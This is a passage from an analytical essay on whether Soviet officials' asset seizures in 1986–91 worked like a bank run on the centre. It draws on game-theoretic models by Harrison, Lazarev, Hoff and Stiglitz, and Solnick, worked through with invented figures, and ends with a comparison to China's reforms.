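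He takes the idea of signalling from the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, who studied the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, in *Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994). A large protest gives people who stayed at home information about the regime that they could not safely get by asking their neighbours.

An example with invented figures shows how quickly such information can change a belief. An official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the centre is doomed. A colleague with good contacts in Moscow has an 80 per cent chance of defecting if the centre is doomed and a 20 per cent chance if it is secure. In 100 such situations, the centre would be doomed in 20, and the colleague would defect in 16 of them. It would be secure in the other 80, and he would also defect in 16 of those. Half of his defections would therefore occur when the centre is doomed, so if he defects,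 the official should raise his estimate from 20 to 50 per cent. A second defection, by someone equally well informed who acts independently, raises it to 80 per cent.

If his break-even belief is 50 per cent, the official is undecided after one defection and defects after two, even if he does not think that having more defectors makes him safer. A threshold model would count every defector equally, but here it matters who defects. A Komsomol secretary about to reach the age limit might defect with a probability of 80 per cent whatever the condition of the centre, so his defection would leave the official's estimate at 20 per cent.

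The same arithmetic shows how loyalty could stop the cascade. If the colleague with good contacts stays loyal when he could have defected, the official's estimate falls from 20 to about 6 per cent. Once officials defect because they have seen others do it, observers learn nothing new about the centre from their decisions, and fifty defections may rest on what two people knew. One convincing piece of good news should then be enough to stop the cascade, at least among officials who have not yet taken anything.

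The Leipzig marches are an imperfect parallel because they were public and observers could estimate their size. A director who moved his plant's money into a bank had good reason to be discreet, and the bank's accounts looked lawful. People in the same ministry or city probably learned of such transfers long before the rest of the country did.

### A dictator and his producers

The centre plays hardly any part in the threshold and signalling explanations, which leave out its decision whether to resist. Harrison's 2002 article models that decision as a game between a dictator and a producer, who represents everyone from factory workers to ministry officials.

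The dictator first decides whether to monitor production, at a cost of *m*. If he does, the producer cannot steal, and the dictator can promise a reward *r* for hard work and a punishment *p* for shirking. If he does not, the producer steals *s*. The producer then decides whether to work hard, which costs her *e* and raises output by *f*. Finally, the dictator decides whether to keep his promises. Punishment also loses him output worth *q*, because sacking or imprisoning people moves them to less productive work.

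The table gives what each side receives, compared with a basic income of *z* for the dictator and *y* for the producer. The figures are invented: *f* = 20, *e* = 10, *m* = 16, *r* = 6, *p* = 4, *q* = 27 and *s* = 4.

| What they do | Dictator | Producer |
|---|---|---|
| He monitors, she works, he pays the reward | *z* + *f* − *m* − *r* = *z* − 2 | *y* + *r* − *e* = *y* − 4 |
| He monitors, she works, he withholds the reward | *z* + *f* − *m* = *z* + 4 | *y* − *e* = *y* − 10 |
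| He monitors, she shirks, he punishes her | *z* − *m* − *q* = *z* − 43 | *y* − *p* = *y* − 4 |
| He monitors, she shirks, he does nothing | *z* − *m* = *z* − 16 | *y* |
| He does not monitor, she works and steals | *z* + *f* − *s* = *z* + 16 | *y* + *s* − *e* = *y* − 6 |
| He does not monitor, she shirks and steals | *z* − *s* = *z* − 4 | *y* + *s* = *y* + 4 |

If they play only once, the dictator gains by breaking his promises. He keeps the reward if she works and saves the cost of punishing her if she shirks. She expects this and shirks. Monitoring then costs him more than theft would, with these figures, so he stops monitoring and she steals as well.

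Repetition makes his promises believable. Suppose he values next year's income at δ = 0.9 of this year's, which makes a steady income starting next year worth nine times its annual amount. If he withholds the reward, he saves 6 now, but the producer stops working and he has to give up monitoring. He receives *z* − 4 instead of *z* − 2 in every later year. That loss of 2 a year is worth 18 to him now, more than the 6 he saves, so he pays the reward.

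### Two ways to collapse

This arrangement lasts as long as some reward is both large enough for the producer and small enough for the dictator. She will work if the reward is at least *e* − *p*, because working then leaves her no worse off than being punished. He will pay if the reward is no more than δ(*f* + *s* − *m*). The system therefore collapses when

δ(*f* + *s* − *m*) < *e* − *p*.

With these figures, this happens when *m* rises above 17.3. The dictator then gives up voluntarily because ruling by command is no longer profitable. Both of Harrison's conditions, as given here, apply when monitoring costs more than theft.

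Harrison's other collapse condition applies when the producer stops believing that he will punish her. She may go on strike to find out, hoping that he will not only tolerate the strike but abandon monitoring and let her steal from then on. Let γ be the value she puts on next year's income, here 0.5. To keep her at work, the reward must now be at least *e* + γ*s*, or 12. But the dictator will bear the cost of punishing a strike only if the reward he has to pay afterwards is no more than *f* + *s* − *m* − *q*(1/δ − 1). No reward meets both requirements when

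*f* + *s* − *m* − *q*(1/δ − 1) < *e* + γ*s*.

With these figures, this happens when *m* rises above 9. When monitoring costs between 9 and 17.3, the dictator gains from ruling but would lose more by defending his rule than by giving in if the producer challenged it. At a cost of 16, punishing a strike would lose him 27 and giving in would lose him future income worth 18, so he gives in. Until she strikes, he keeps collecting that income, and no one can tell from the plant's output that he is bluffing.

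Harrison's lower limit seems too low for a dictator who can restore fear with a single crackdown. Suppose monitoring costs 12, which is well inside Harrison's range. If one crackdown made the producer willing to work for a reward of 6 again, the dictator would save future income worth 54 at a cost of 27, so he would punish the strike. He would give in only if she continued to demand 12. For such a dictator, the dangerous range in the example begins at 15.

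Two things protected a Soviet leader in this range. The government kept its costs secret, so producers could not work out when he would gain by giving in. He had also inherited a reputation for enforcement from Stalin, who encouraged the belief that he would punish shirkers whatever the consequences. Harrison thinks that decades of reform wore this reputation down. Each time the leaders relaxed controls and then reimposed them, they showed that the rules could change. Reimposing controls could not restore the reputation, because it depended on an unbroken record.

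He also argues that the costs were rising. As workers became better educated, sacking or imprisoning one wasted more skill. As evidence that monitoring costs rose, he cites the growth of Communist Party membership from 3 per cent of adults in the mid-1930s to 9 per cent in the late 1980s, because Party members helped to check on their own workplaces. This evidence is weak, since other economists explain the growth as a way of buying support, and official figures show that the share of public employees in administration stayed at about 2 per cent for decades.

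### The strikes of 1989

In the summer of 1989 Soviet workers went on strike for higher pay on a scale never before seen under Soviet rule. Past leaders had met such unrest with repression, but Gorbachev's government made concessions. Harrison believes that this exposed the threat of repression as a bluff. Producers saw that the regime would respond to pressure and immediately demanded more for hard work. The leadership could neither meet their demands nor punish everyone who stopped working.

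Harrison bases this on the order of events. Between 1985 and 1988, wage growth rose from 2.9 to 8.3 per cent, and the increase in shop prices needed to match demand rose from 19 to 27 per cent. Yet output per head grew by 1.3 per cent in 1988 and 0.7 per cent in 1989, and the collapse began only in 1990. Harrison reasons that if workers had already decided their wages were not worth the effort, output should have fallen before the strikes.

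Annual figures are too coarse to isolate the effect of the strikes from everything else that happened in 1989 and 1990. The strikes came too late to explain how the seizures began, since by then Komsomol branches had been in business for two years and ministries had started to grant leases. But they may have changed the scale of later seizures. Although the strikes themselves transferred no property, an official who saw strikers win concessions had reason to expect a lighter penalty for taking a workshop.

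Harrison's game explains why punishment might fail, but not how one plant's defection leads to another's, because a single producer represents all of them. It also does not distinguish a leader who lacks the means to punish from one who thinks punishment is wrong or misjudges the consequences. Harrison suggests that an inexperienced leader might not realise how much the system depended on his reputation. If so, a crackdown in 1989 could have been well within Gorbachev's means.

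In the game, a firm response can stop a cascade early. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader from 1982 to 1984, tightened workplace monitoring and penalties in 1983, and effort improved for a few years. But the lapses in discipline he faced were small compared with the strikes of 1989.

### More to steal, more to defend

In Harrison's game, having more wealth to steal makes the system more stable. This contradicts the simplest version of the bank-run theory, whose break-even calculation implies that a more valuable asset always makes an official more willing to defect.

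Suppose the amount the producer could steal each year doubles from 4 to 8. Striking becomes more attractive, so the reward needed to prevent it rises from 12 to 14. But the dictator would now lose 8 a year by giving up monitoring, so the largest reward at which he will still punish a strike rises from 5 to 9. The monitoring cost above which he can no longer defend his rule rises from 9 to 11. His motive to resist grows faster than her motive to strike because he would lose the full amount, while she could start stealing only next year and discounts that gain by half.

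The two calculations disagree because the break-even formula holds the fine constant, while the dictator in Harrison's model decides how hard to fight based on what he stands to lose. Harrison's result is a useful correction to the formula, but it depends on three assumptions that don't fit the Soviet case well.

The dictator must know what he is about to lose. Gorbachev expected looser controls to raise output, and Harrison suggests that a leader in his position might underestimate how much people would steal.

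The producer's gain must also be similar to the dictator's loss. With these figures, more wealth would weaken the system if she could make each stolen asset worth more than twice as much to her as it was to him. A director who turned idle account money into cash may have been in roughly that position.

Finally, the people who monitor for the dictator must be loyal. Harrison treats the central planners as loyal agents, based on archival research mostly about the Stalin era. By 1990, managers were making side-payments to the officials directly above them. An inspector who takes a share of the proceeds has more reason to ignore the theft as the proceeds grow, whatever his leader would prefer.

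### Why asset strippers oppose the law

A defection can also change what the defector wants from politics. In *After the Big Bang?* (2004), Hoff and Stiglitz studied people who control enterprises in a country without secure property rights. Each can build up his enterprise or strip its assets. Building pays well only if courts will protect the investment and enforce contracts, so those who build want the rule of law. Those who strip assets take the money and leave, so the rule of law does little for them and may get in their way. As more people strip, support for the rule of law falls, making it less likely to emerge. The expected return from building then falls, and more people strip.

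Hoff and Stiglitz illustrate this with a numerical example. A person who builds earns 1 under the rule of law and ¼ without it. A person who strips assets earns between 0 and 1, depending on their talent for it, and all levels of talent are equally common. If a share *x* of people strip, the rule of law emerges with probability (1 − *x*)². Building therefore earns ¼ + ¾(1 − *x*)² on average, and everyone who can earn more than that by stripping will strip.

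If nobody strips assets, the rule of law is certain, building yields 1 and nobody wants to strip. But this situation is unstable. The table shows the formula's results for each round after 10 per cent of people start stripping for some unrelated reason.

| Share who strip (per cent) | Chance of the rule of law (per cent) | Average value of building |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 74 | 0.80 |
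| 20 | 64 | 0.73 |
| 27 | 54 | 0.65 |
| 35 | 42 | 0.57 |
| 43 | 32 | 0.49 |
| 51 | 24 | 0.43 |
| … | … | … |
| 67 | 11 | 0.33 |

The process stops when two thirds of people are stripping assets and the rule of law has only a one-in-nine chance of being established. Everyone would do at least as well building value under the rule of law as stripping assets without it, but no individual can establish the rule of law alone.

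People who support the rule of law regardless of their own interests can limit the spread of stripping. If they make up 10 per cent of the population in this example, the final share of strippers falls from 67 to 52 per cent, because their support also makes building more attractive to others. If they make up a third, stripping dies out.

Hoff and Stiglitz argue that an owner cannot count on the profits from running a company well unless he trusts the law to protect his property, but he can strip its assets and send them to countries where the law already does so. They were explaining Russia after 1991, when many reformers expected private owners to demand good laws, and observers asked why anyone would steal from Gazprom if he could make billions by running it well. In a 1999 survey, about three quarters of firms in Russia did not trust the legal system to uphold their contract and property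 rights. This fits the model, but firms would also distrust courts that were weak for other reasons.

The model needs adjusting for the years before 1991. Soviet officials could not vote for or against the rule of law, but they could choose which of Moscow's orders to carry out. A director who had moved a workshop into his own cooperative had reason to resist any authority that might inspect the contract, which made him a political opponent of the centre even if he had not been one before. He did not necessarily oppose law in general, because a new government could offer to recognise the workshop as his, while a court that enforced the old Soviet rules might have returned it to the ministry.

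## Did officials expect the centre to fall, and did their seizures bring it down?

The bank-run theory claims that officials took assets because they doubted the centre's future, and that their seizures helped to destroy it. These claims need separate evidence. Officials could have ruined the state without thinking about its future, since a director who hides a workshop from inspectors weakens the centre whether or not he expects it to fall. They could also have foreseen a collapse that would have happened without them.

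### Young people stop joining the Party

Nobody surveyed Soviet officials each year about how long they thought the system would last, so the economist Valery Lazarev (2003), in *Promotion Contracts and Support for the Soviet Regime*, uses the number of people who joined the Communist Party as candidates, or probationary members, as a substitute. He treats joining as an investment. Candidates paid dues, worked harder and helped to supervise their fellow workers, and at first they got nothing in return. Years later, some of them could hope for a post with a much higher income. Anyone who thought these posts would soon disappear had no reason to join.

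Candidate numbers seem to have responded to the value of a Party career. Lazarev found, in data on the Soviet republics from 1956 to 1968, that a larger gap between officials' incomes and ordinary wages attracted more candidates. Recruitment was high and volatile under Stalin, then low and slowly declining. He writes that the number was "approaching zero" in the regime's last years. Paul Gregory, the economist who wrote the Hoover Institution essay on the end of the Soviet system, calls this a "resounding vote of no confidence".

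McAllister and White report that the Party still had more than 300,000 candidates in January 1990, among over 19 million members, so the absolute number was not close to zero. Lazarev's impression may come from one of his charts, which plots candidates as a percentage of the labour force on a scale that runs up to 20 per cent. There, 300,000 people are about 0.2 per cent, and twice as many would also look like zero. Later in the same paper, he calls the fall from 1987 to 1990 moderate compared with some earlier ones.

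The number of candidates for Party membership did fall under Gorbachev, but doubt about the future is only one possible reason. Lazarev estimates the value of a Party career by multiplying the reward (the average administrative salary divided by the average wage) by the chance of getting it (the number of administrative jobs divided by the number of Party members). This index rose while the number of candidates fell. Young people may have stopped believing the posts would last, or they may have found something better to do.

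An example with invented figures shows how different these two explanations are. A young engineer can become a candidate and do Party work for ten years, an effort he values at 120 roubles a year. He then has a one-in-five chance of a post that pays 2,400 roubles a year more than his job for twenty years. Without discounting, he puts in 1,200 roubles' worth of effort for an average gain of 9,600. Doubt about the Party's future will deter him only if he thinks the posts have less than a one-in-eight chance of surviving. But if a cooperative offers him an extra 1,200 roubles a year for the same ten years and leaves him no time for Party work, he will gain 12,000 by turning the Party down, even if he is certain that it will rule forever.

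Lazarev and Gregory both think that new ways of earning money drew young people away. If so, the candidate figures mainly reflect a rise in what people could get outside the hierarchy (*V* in the break-even formula) and are weak evidence about *x*, how likely people thought the centre was to fall.

The Party also influenced how many people joined, since it decided how many it wanted. Lazarev finds that recruitment largely followed the rate of investment, which had been declining since the early 1970s. Promotion had also become very slow. Under Stalin and Khrushchev, officials rarely held high posts for more than two decades, but by the early 1980s those at the top had been there for about four. A Party career had therefore become a poor prospect for newcomers long before anyone had reason to doubt the Soviet Union's survival. Most of the people who declined to join in 1989 were also not the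 ones moving workshops into cooperatives.

### When safety ends the system

Lazarev's theory of why the regime ended makes nearly the opposite prediction from a bank run. He divides the Party into bosses, who hold the well-paid posts, and activists, who work for them in the hope of promotion. The activists' work raises each boss's income from *R*₀ to *R*. In exchange, a boss must retire after *T*b years to make room for them. If the bosses end this bargain, they earn only *R*₀, but they can keep their positions for as long as they expect the regime to last, which is *T*m years. With a discount rate of *r*, they will keep the bargain as long as

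*R* / *R*₀ ≥ (1 − e^(−*rT*m)) / (1 − e^(−*rT*b)).

Suppose the discount rate is 5 per cent and bosses must retire after 20 years. If they expect the regime to last 40 years, the activists must raise their income by at least 37 per cent to make the bargain worthwhile. If they expect it to last 25 years, 13 per cent is enough, because they lose only five years of income by retiring on time. Bosses therefore keep to the old system only while they doubt the regime will last. Lazarev suggests that they abandoned it when the Cold War ended. The external threat receded, and foreign credit and trade gave them new sources of income.

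The two theories disagree because they make different assumptions about what survives a collapse. In Solnick's model, an official keeps the asset he has taken when the centre falls, so the risk of collapse encourages him to take it. In Lazarev's inequality, a boss who ends the bargain keeps his income only for as long as the regime lasts, so the same risk discourages him from ending it. Solnick's model fits an official who believed that his own company would outlive the Soviet state, while one who expected any successor government to confiscate it was closer to Lazarev's case. Neither Solnick nor Lazarev has direct evidence of which belief was more common.

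### When did collapse look likely?

If fear of collapse drove the seizures, they should have followed signs that the centre was failing. The table compares the two.

| Period | What officials were doing | How the centre looked |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–88 | Opening youth centres and cooperatives; granting the first leases | Output was growing, and most Western specialists expected the system to muddle along |
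| 1989 | Turning the gas ministry into a concern; signing more leases; founding banks | Mass strikes won concessions, and Communist governments fell in eastern Europe |
| 1990 | Moving Party money into banks; setting up small enterprises | The Party lost its constitutional monopoly, and output began to fall |
| August–December 1991 | Turning most of the remaining industrial ministries into concerns; privatizing leased plants | The coup failed, the authorities suspended the Party, and the Union dissolved |

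The earliest ventures do not fit the theory well. In *Biznes-elita i oligarkhi* (2002), the sociologist Olga Kryshtanovskaya reconstructs how they began. On 25 July 1986 the Party's Central Committee approved the Komsomol's plan for a national system of youth centres. By December 1987 more than 60 were open. In August 1988 the government let Komsomol enterprises set their own prices for paid services, exempted their imports from customs duty and confirmed tax exemptions for their joint ventures with state plants. According to Kryshtanovskaya, the Party's leaders were sure everything would stay under their control.

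By the middle of 1989 the Komsomol's administrators were reporting many complaints about youth centres that resold computers and video equipment at inflated prices, and some cases had led to criminal proceedings. In August the Komsomol's secretariat ordered its committees to restrict their enterprises to approved business. The officials who gave permission in 1986 were evidently not preparing for the end of the state, and those who used it were acting legally.

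Kryshtanovskaya argues that senior officials chose young Komsomol members, whom she calls "the authorised", to run risky businesses with state money. On her account, the system appointed the first entrepreneurs, and the Party lost its influence over them as they grew rich. This would make the early businesses a failed delegation rather than a run. She can show that the authorities granted the privileges, but it is much harder to show that they assigned particular people to use them, and a Komsomol background is not enough to establish it.

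Better signs of doubt date from 1990. In March the Party's treasurer warned that rivals would attack its property, and by the autumn some ministry officials expected to depend on factory managers for their income. *Collapse*, a history by Vladislav Zubok reviewed in American Affairs, quotes a Russian newspaper columnist who wrote in 1990 that officials were offering the democrats an unspoken deal in which they would not use force if the democrats let them "retreat safely and with full pockets".

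These are the views of a few people, and some concerned a ministry or the Party rather than the Soviet state. Other officials, such as the vice minister of metallurgy, still wanted to keep central planning. But an official who expected his own ministry to lose its power to reward and punish him had the same reason to join a run as one who foresaw the end of the Soviet Union.

Interviews conducted afterwards are less reliable evidence of what officials expected. The economist David Kotz and the journalist Fred Weir spoke to more than 50 former Soviet leaders, advisers, new businessmen and others for *Revolution from Above*, their 1997 book on the end of the Soviet system, according to its Routledge page. People who know that something happened tend to remember having expected it, and those who had become rich had a reason to describe themselves as farsighted.

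Losing faith in socialism is also different from expecting collapse. Popov (2018), in *How the Soviet elite lost faith in socialism in the 1980s*, recalls Lenin's 1919 claim that socialism would defeat capitalism by making labour more productive. An official who judged the Soviet economy by that standard might well have stopped believing in socialism but still expected the state to pay his salary until he retired.

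### Taking what the law allowed

The simplest explanation for the early seizures is that they had become legal and profitable. Gregory tests this by comparing Gorbachev's reform with one that Alexei Kosygin, then prime minister, introduced in 1965. Kosygin gave enterprises fewer targets and let them keep some profit for bonuses and investment. But the bonuses were modest, the authorities monitored managers' earnings strictly, and the banks still controlled enterprises' spending. The bureaucracy lost power and managers gained little, so few people had reason to support the reform, and officials sabotaged it.

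Gorbachev's reforms gave managers far more to gain, through cooperatives, leases and banks of their own. Officials who lost the power to give orders could sell licences and permits instead. Gregory concludes that neither group sabotaged the reform because both now stood to gain from it.

Officials had been ready to disregard the leadership before the seizures began. In April 1985 the economist Anders Åslund asked Gennady Kulik, a senior official in the agriculture ministry, what a new decree by Gorbachev meant. "Not a thing!" Kulik replied, and asked why he should care about a decree from the Party's general secretary. Kulik's contempt for orders came from long experience of a system he presumably expected to continue. An official could therefore think the centre was weak without thinking it was about to fall.

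The speed of the seizures also does not show whether officials expected the centre to fall. A manager who emptied his plant's account in 1989 could have feared instead that the centre would recover its strength. Gregory notes that managers had seen many reforms come and go and knew that the leadership could cut off their new income at any time, so they had reason to strip assets quickly. Depositors in a bank run, by contrast, hurry because they fear the bank will fail.

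The rush of late 1991 is the best evidence that expectations mattered. Price gaps had existed for years and concerns had been legal since August 1989, yet many ministries became concerns only after the coup had failed. The profits on offer can't explain that timing, and the obvious explanation is that officials saw the Union government no longer had a future. But other motives could also have contributed. Both the Soviet and Russian parliaments had passed privatization laws in July, so managers had reason to act before an official programme took the decision away from them. A ministry whose government was disappearing also had to become something else if its staff wanted to keep their jobs.

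The evidence therefore suggests that officials' motives changed over time. In 1987 and 1988, they mostly took advantage of new rules and old prices. Doubts about the centre probably added to the seizures of 1990, and the months after the coup are hard to explain without them.

### Did anyone plan it?

According to Simon Clarke's review of their book, Kotz and Weir argue that the elite dismantled the Soviet system in pursuit of its own interests, and deny that the system collapsed. The planned economy had slowed down but still worked, and few ordinary citizens wanted American-style capitalism. In a referendum nine months before the Soviet Union dissolved, 76.4 per cent voted to preserve it. Kotz and Weir argue that most of the elite backed Boris Yeltsin against Gorbachev because they concluded that a democratic form of socialism would take away their power and privileges, while capitalism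 might increase both. Kotz (2006) says more bluntly in *Socialism and Capitalism* that top officials abandoned the system to enrich themselves.

Michael Ellman and Vladimir Kontorovich reached a different conclusion in *The Destruction of the Soviet Economic System: An Insiders' History* (1998). As Gregory quotes them, they found no evidence that officials had toppled the system to turn their power into private wealth, and they attributed the officials' later success to "individual survival skills rather than some grand design".

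Gregory finds this hard to accept, because it would mean that the people who gained most from the system's end conspicuously lacked foresight. He thinks it safer to assume that they foresaw their gains and supported the change for that reason. In his model, members of the elite periodically compare the existing system with an alternative, and the system changes when enough of them prefer the alternative.

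Gregory's own account gives reasons to doubt that officials saw so far ahead. Gosplan, Gossnab and the military-industrial agencies carried out Gorbachev's reforms without protest, although they disliked them. An aide to Gorbachev recalled that nobody knew concretely what needed to be done. Gregory also calls the failure to predict the Soviet system's end the greatest intelligence failure of the twentieth century. If foreign governments and Gorbachev's own advisers did not see it coming, a plant director in Perm probably did not either, though he could easily see that a cooperative would pay him three times his salary.

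The bank-run theory doesn't require a plot, so much of this dispute doesn't bear on it. Depositors who join a run have not agreed to destroy the bank, and many would prefer it to survive. If thousands of officials damaged the centre by each protecting themselves, historians would find plenty of individual survival skills and no grand design, which is what Ellman and Kontorovich found. Evidence against a conspiracy counts against the strongest versions of Kotz and Weir's argument, but not against Solnick's.

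That also makes Solnick's theory harder to refute. The absence of a plan is consistent with a run, but also with uncoordinated opportunism. Distinguishing the two would require evidence that some officials took assets because they had seen others do so, or would have stayed loyal if their colleagues had. Studies of the leadership's intentions cannot provide that evidence.

### What later wealth proves

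Many writers have taken the fortunes of the 1990s as evidence of what officials intended in the 1980s. They usually cite Kryshtanovskaya and the political scientist Stephen White, who found that in 1994 former holders of nomenklatura posts made up 82 per cent of Russia's regional administrative elite and 61 per cent of its business elite. Lazarev (2001), who reports these figures in *Evolution and transformation of the Soviet elite*, thinks both shares probably rose afterwards, because former officials were still moving onto company boards in the middle of the decade.

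The old elite's share in business had risen. In the early 1990s most leading businessmen were either young Komsomol officials or professionals who had never sought a Party career. When the government privatized industry, more factory managers joined them, and the share of these younger groups fell to 42 per cent by 1994. Part of the old elite's success therefore came after the Soviet Union had ended, from a state programme that favoured people already in charge.

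Continuity was weakest at the very top. *New Top Elites for Old in Russian Politics* (1999) compares the 135 members of the top political elite in late 1988 with the 98 members in 1996. Hardly anyone passed directly from one group to the other. Many of the old leaders ended up in lesser elite positions, and most of the new ones had previously held fairly senior jobs. If the top leaders had planned a transition for their own benefit, the plan largely failed. This fits a theory in which people lower down, who controlled assets directly, did best.

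Lane (1997), in *Transition under Eltsin*, argues that the nomenklatura was never a unified political elite, so counting its former members cannot show whether the old elite survived or a new one replaced it. A collective-farm chairman and a Politburo member both held nomenklatura posts but had little else in common.

The share of the business elite who were former officials is also a poor guide to how officials fared after the Soviet Union ended. Suppose Russia's business elite in 1994 consisted of 1,000 people, 610 of whom had held nomenklatura posts. If the nomenklatura list had contained a million posts, as it did in Stalin's time, only about one former official in 1,600 would have reached the business elite. An official deciding in 1988 whether to abandon the system faced odds much closer to one in 1,600 than to 61%.

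Even a high chance of success would not establish intent. Former officials had contacts, education and management experience, and they already held the offices from which privatization started. They would have had these advantages in almost any new system, including one they had tried to prevent. Lazarev asks whether the elite's success was luck or a rational choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. He admits that the second answer "has certain appeal for an economist", but that appeal is not evidence for it.

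### Revenue, supplies and money

The seizures could have damaged the centre by reducing its revenue, disrupting supplies or undermining its control of money. They did not start the budget crisis, because the deficit had already passed 8.5 per cent of national output in 1987, before the law on cooperatives existed and when Komsomol businesses were only beginning.

The direct loss of revenue was probably modest afterwards too. At the start of 1992 state enterprises still produced 96 per cent of Russia's industrial output. If all other producers had paid no tax, and profits had been proportional to output, the state would have lost about 4 per cent of its revenue from industry. The true figure could be higher, since cooperatives earned unusually large profits and managers of state plants also diverted money that these statistics do not include. It would have to be several times higher to explain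 the Soviet government's deficit.

The effect is easier to see in the Communist Party, whose income from dues fell by over 40 per cent during 1990, partly because its branches were keeping money back. By withholding tax revenue from Moscow in 1991, the republics probably harmed the Union budget more than any group of managers did. Elected governments made that decision, and it would have hurt the centre even if every factory director had stayed loyal.

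Diverting goods could do more damage than diverting profits, because Soviet plants depended on one another for parts. Suppose a tractor factory needs all five components to finish a tractor, and each comes from a different supplier. If each supplier independently fails to supply 5 per cent of its customers, the factory has a 77 per cent chance of receiving all five. If each fails to supply 20 per cent, as in the earlier example of the lathe cooperative, the chance falls to 33 per cent.

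| Customers each supplier lets down (per cent) | Chance of receiving all five components (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 77 |
| 10 | 59 |
| 20 | 33 |

This calculation exaggerates the loss of output, because the missing components still exist. The works can buy them from a cooperative at three times the price or trade tractors for them, much as the truck maker ZIL traded its trucks. But its director then has less reason to obey the ministry, whose control over supplies had been one of its main sources of power over him. He also needs goods to barter, so he fails to deliver to more of his customers. Of the three channels, supply works most like a bank run, because each diversion gives the next director a stronger reason to divert. It also affects directors who do not want to get rich and have no opinion about the future of the Soviet Union.

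The third channel was money. Kryshtanovskaya believes that the youth centres set off inflation by turning enterprises' account money into cash. The youth centres certainly contributed, but so did bonuses and special payments, which grew from 25 to 42 per cent of workers' pay during the 1980s. If basic pay had stayed the same, that growth alone would have raised total pay by about 29 per cent. While shop prices stayed fixed, most of the extra money could only lengthen the queues. The centre had also loosened its control of wages through the Law on State Enterprise.

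### Gorbachev, the lobbies and the missing defenders

Some historians think that all of this was secondary to Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions. The Nation's *The End of the Story?* argues that Communist rule had ended by December 1989, when the Party could no longer relay orders to other institutions, and that "one man is responsible", meaning Gorbachev. Gregory also emphasises Gorbachev's role. He points out that output kept growing until the system's last two years. By then, Gorbachev had weakened the ministries with the enterprise law of 1987 and closed the Central Committee's industrial departments in 1988. In Gregory's view, the destruction of the system caused the economic decline, rather than the other way round.

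Hahn (2015), in *Perestroika's Demise*, describes a political version of the same process. The Soviet Party and state were unusually intertwined. Gorbachev gradually separated their functions, which weakened the arrangements that had held both together. When the Party's rule ended in August 1991, the state collapsed within months. The seizures are not needed to explain why the state fell so soon after the Party.

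Gorbachev's decisions explain why the opportunities appeared when they did, but not why he could not withdraw them. Andropov had tightened discipline in 1983 with some success, and Soviet leaders had reversed earlier reforms. By 1990, however, a reversal would have meant closing thousands of businesses in which managers, their superiors and their suppliers all had a share. The seizures may have done more to make the crisis hard to reverse than to cause it.

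The historian Chris Miller instead sees powerful agricultural and industrial lobbies as the main obstacle, according to a review by the economist Sergei Guriev. Miller argues that Gorbachev had studied and understood China's reforms and tried to introduce similar ones in farming and industry, but that the lobbies blocked him and his failure to overcome them led to the country's bankruptcy and collapse. Guriev broadly agrees, but also discusses other explanations and asks why Gorbachev's state had so little capacity to act.

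Miller's lobbies did not behave like depositors in a run, because farms and factories that lived on subsidies needed a centre that could keep paying them. Their managers therefore had a reason to keep the centre alive, though they could still bankrupt it by refusing to give anything up. Many directors probably asked Moscow for subsidised inputs while selling part of the output through a cooperative. If so, the centre lost money through loyal as well as disloyal behaviour, and the accounts of a single plant would not show which had cost it more.

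The Nation's *The Soviet Union, R.I.P.?* reports that most Russians blame the Soviet Union's end on a combination of the way Gorbachev carried out his reforms, Yeltsin's struggle for power against him, and officials who in 1991 were more interested in privatizing the state's wealth than in defending it. This last cause concerns officials' willingness to defend the state, which is different from the claim that their seizures drained it. An official who already had a bank or a trading company had less reason to fight for the centre than one who had taken nothing and would lose his income if it fell.

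According to American Affairs, Zubok suggests that the looters may have regarded the property they took as payment for not defending the Soviet state with a violent crackdown. Lazarev notes that the state ended peacefully despite its enormous army, secret police and tradition of ruthless repression, and concludes that no significant economic interest still favoured the old system.

The coup of August 1991 shows that some senior officials wanted to save the centre. Lazarev himself traces the attempt to their anger at Gorbachev's policy of forcing high-ranking Party officials into retirement. To connect the coup's failure with the seizures, one would have to show that officials who had acquired property were less willing to support the coup than those who had not. Soldiers and officials could also have held back, whether or not they had acquired property, because they disliked bloodshed, doubted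 the plotters' competence or expected Yeltsin to win.

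## Why did Chinese officials not break up their state in the same way?

China gave its local officials more control over money and firms than Gorbachev gave his, yet the Chinese Communist Party kept its hierarchy together and still governs. Solnick made this comparison because, if decentralisation alone caused such hierarchies to collapse, China's should have been more likely to collapse than the Soviet Union's. He argued that it survived because the leadership in Beijing could still monitor its officials and kept its reputation for disciplining them, and because firms with mixed ownership made taking state assets less attractive to officials.

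Each reason raises an official's break-even belief, 1 − *V* / (*L* + *F*). For the Soviet official after the reforms, loyalty (*L*) is worth 12, the asset (*V*) is worth 14 and the expected fine (*F*) is 4. The expected fine is the penalty (20) multiplied by the chance that the leadership discovers the offence (0.4) and the chance that it punishes an offence it discovers (0.5). The table changes one factor at a time, and all the figures are invented.

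| What differs from the Soviet case | *L* | *F* | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Better monitoring (discovery 0.6) | 12 | 6 | 0.22 |
| Stronger reputation (punishment 0.9) | 12 | 7.2 | 0.27 |
| Both | 12 | 10.8 | 0.39 |
| Profitable posts only | 18 | 4 | 0.36 |
| All three | 18 | 10.8 | 0.51 |

Monitoring and reputation strengthen each other's effect. Monitoring alone adds 2 to the fine and reputation alone adds 3.2, but together they add 6.8, because inspectors deter nobody if their superiors ignore what they find.

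### What could Beijing see?

Padgett explains in *The Politics of Communist Economic Reform* (2012) that in both China and the Soviet Union, the Party checked on industry separately from the ministries, which made it harder for officials to lie about their results. Gorbachev gave up much of this supervision in 1988, but Deng Xiaoping kept using the Party hierarchy, relying on provincial and local Party officials to carry out his reforms in China.

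The fiscal contracts China introduced in 1987 made it easy for Beijing to check whether provinces had sent the revenue they owed. Suppose a province collects 100 million yuan and has agreed to send 30 million to Beijing. Beijing only has to check that the 30 million arrives. If the province collects 120 million the next year, it keeps the extra 20 million, which gives its officials a reason to help local business. According to Solnick, Beijing's share of tax revenue grew in the early 1980s and then settled at about 30 per cent, after adjustment for borrowing. Local governments tried various schemes to pay less, but they kept paying, whereas the Soviet republics withheld revenue from Moscow in 1991. Beijing's income could still fall while its share remained stable, however, because local governments could shrink the total by keeping money off their books.

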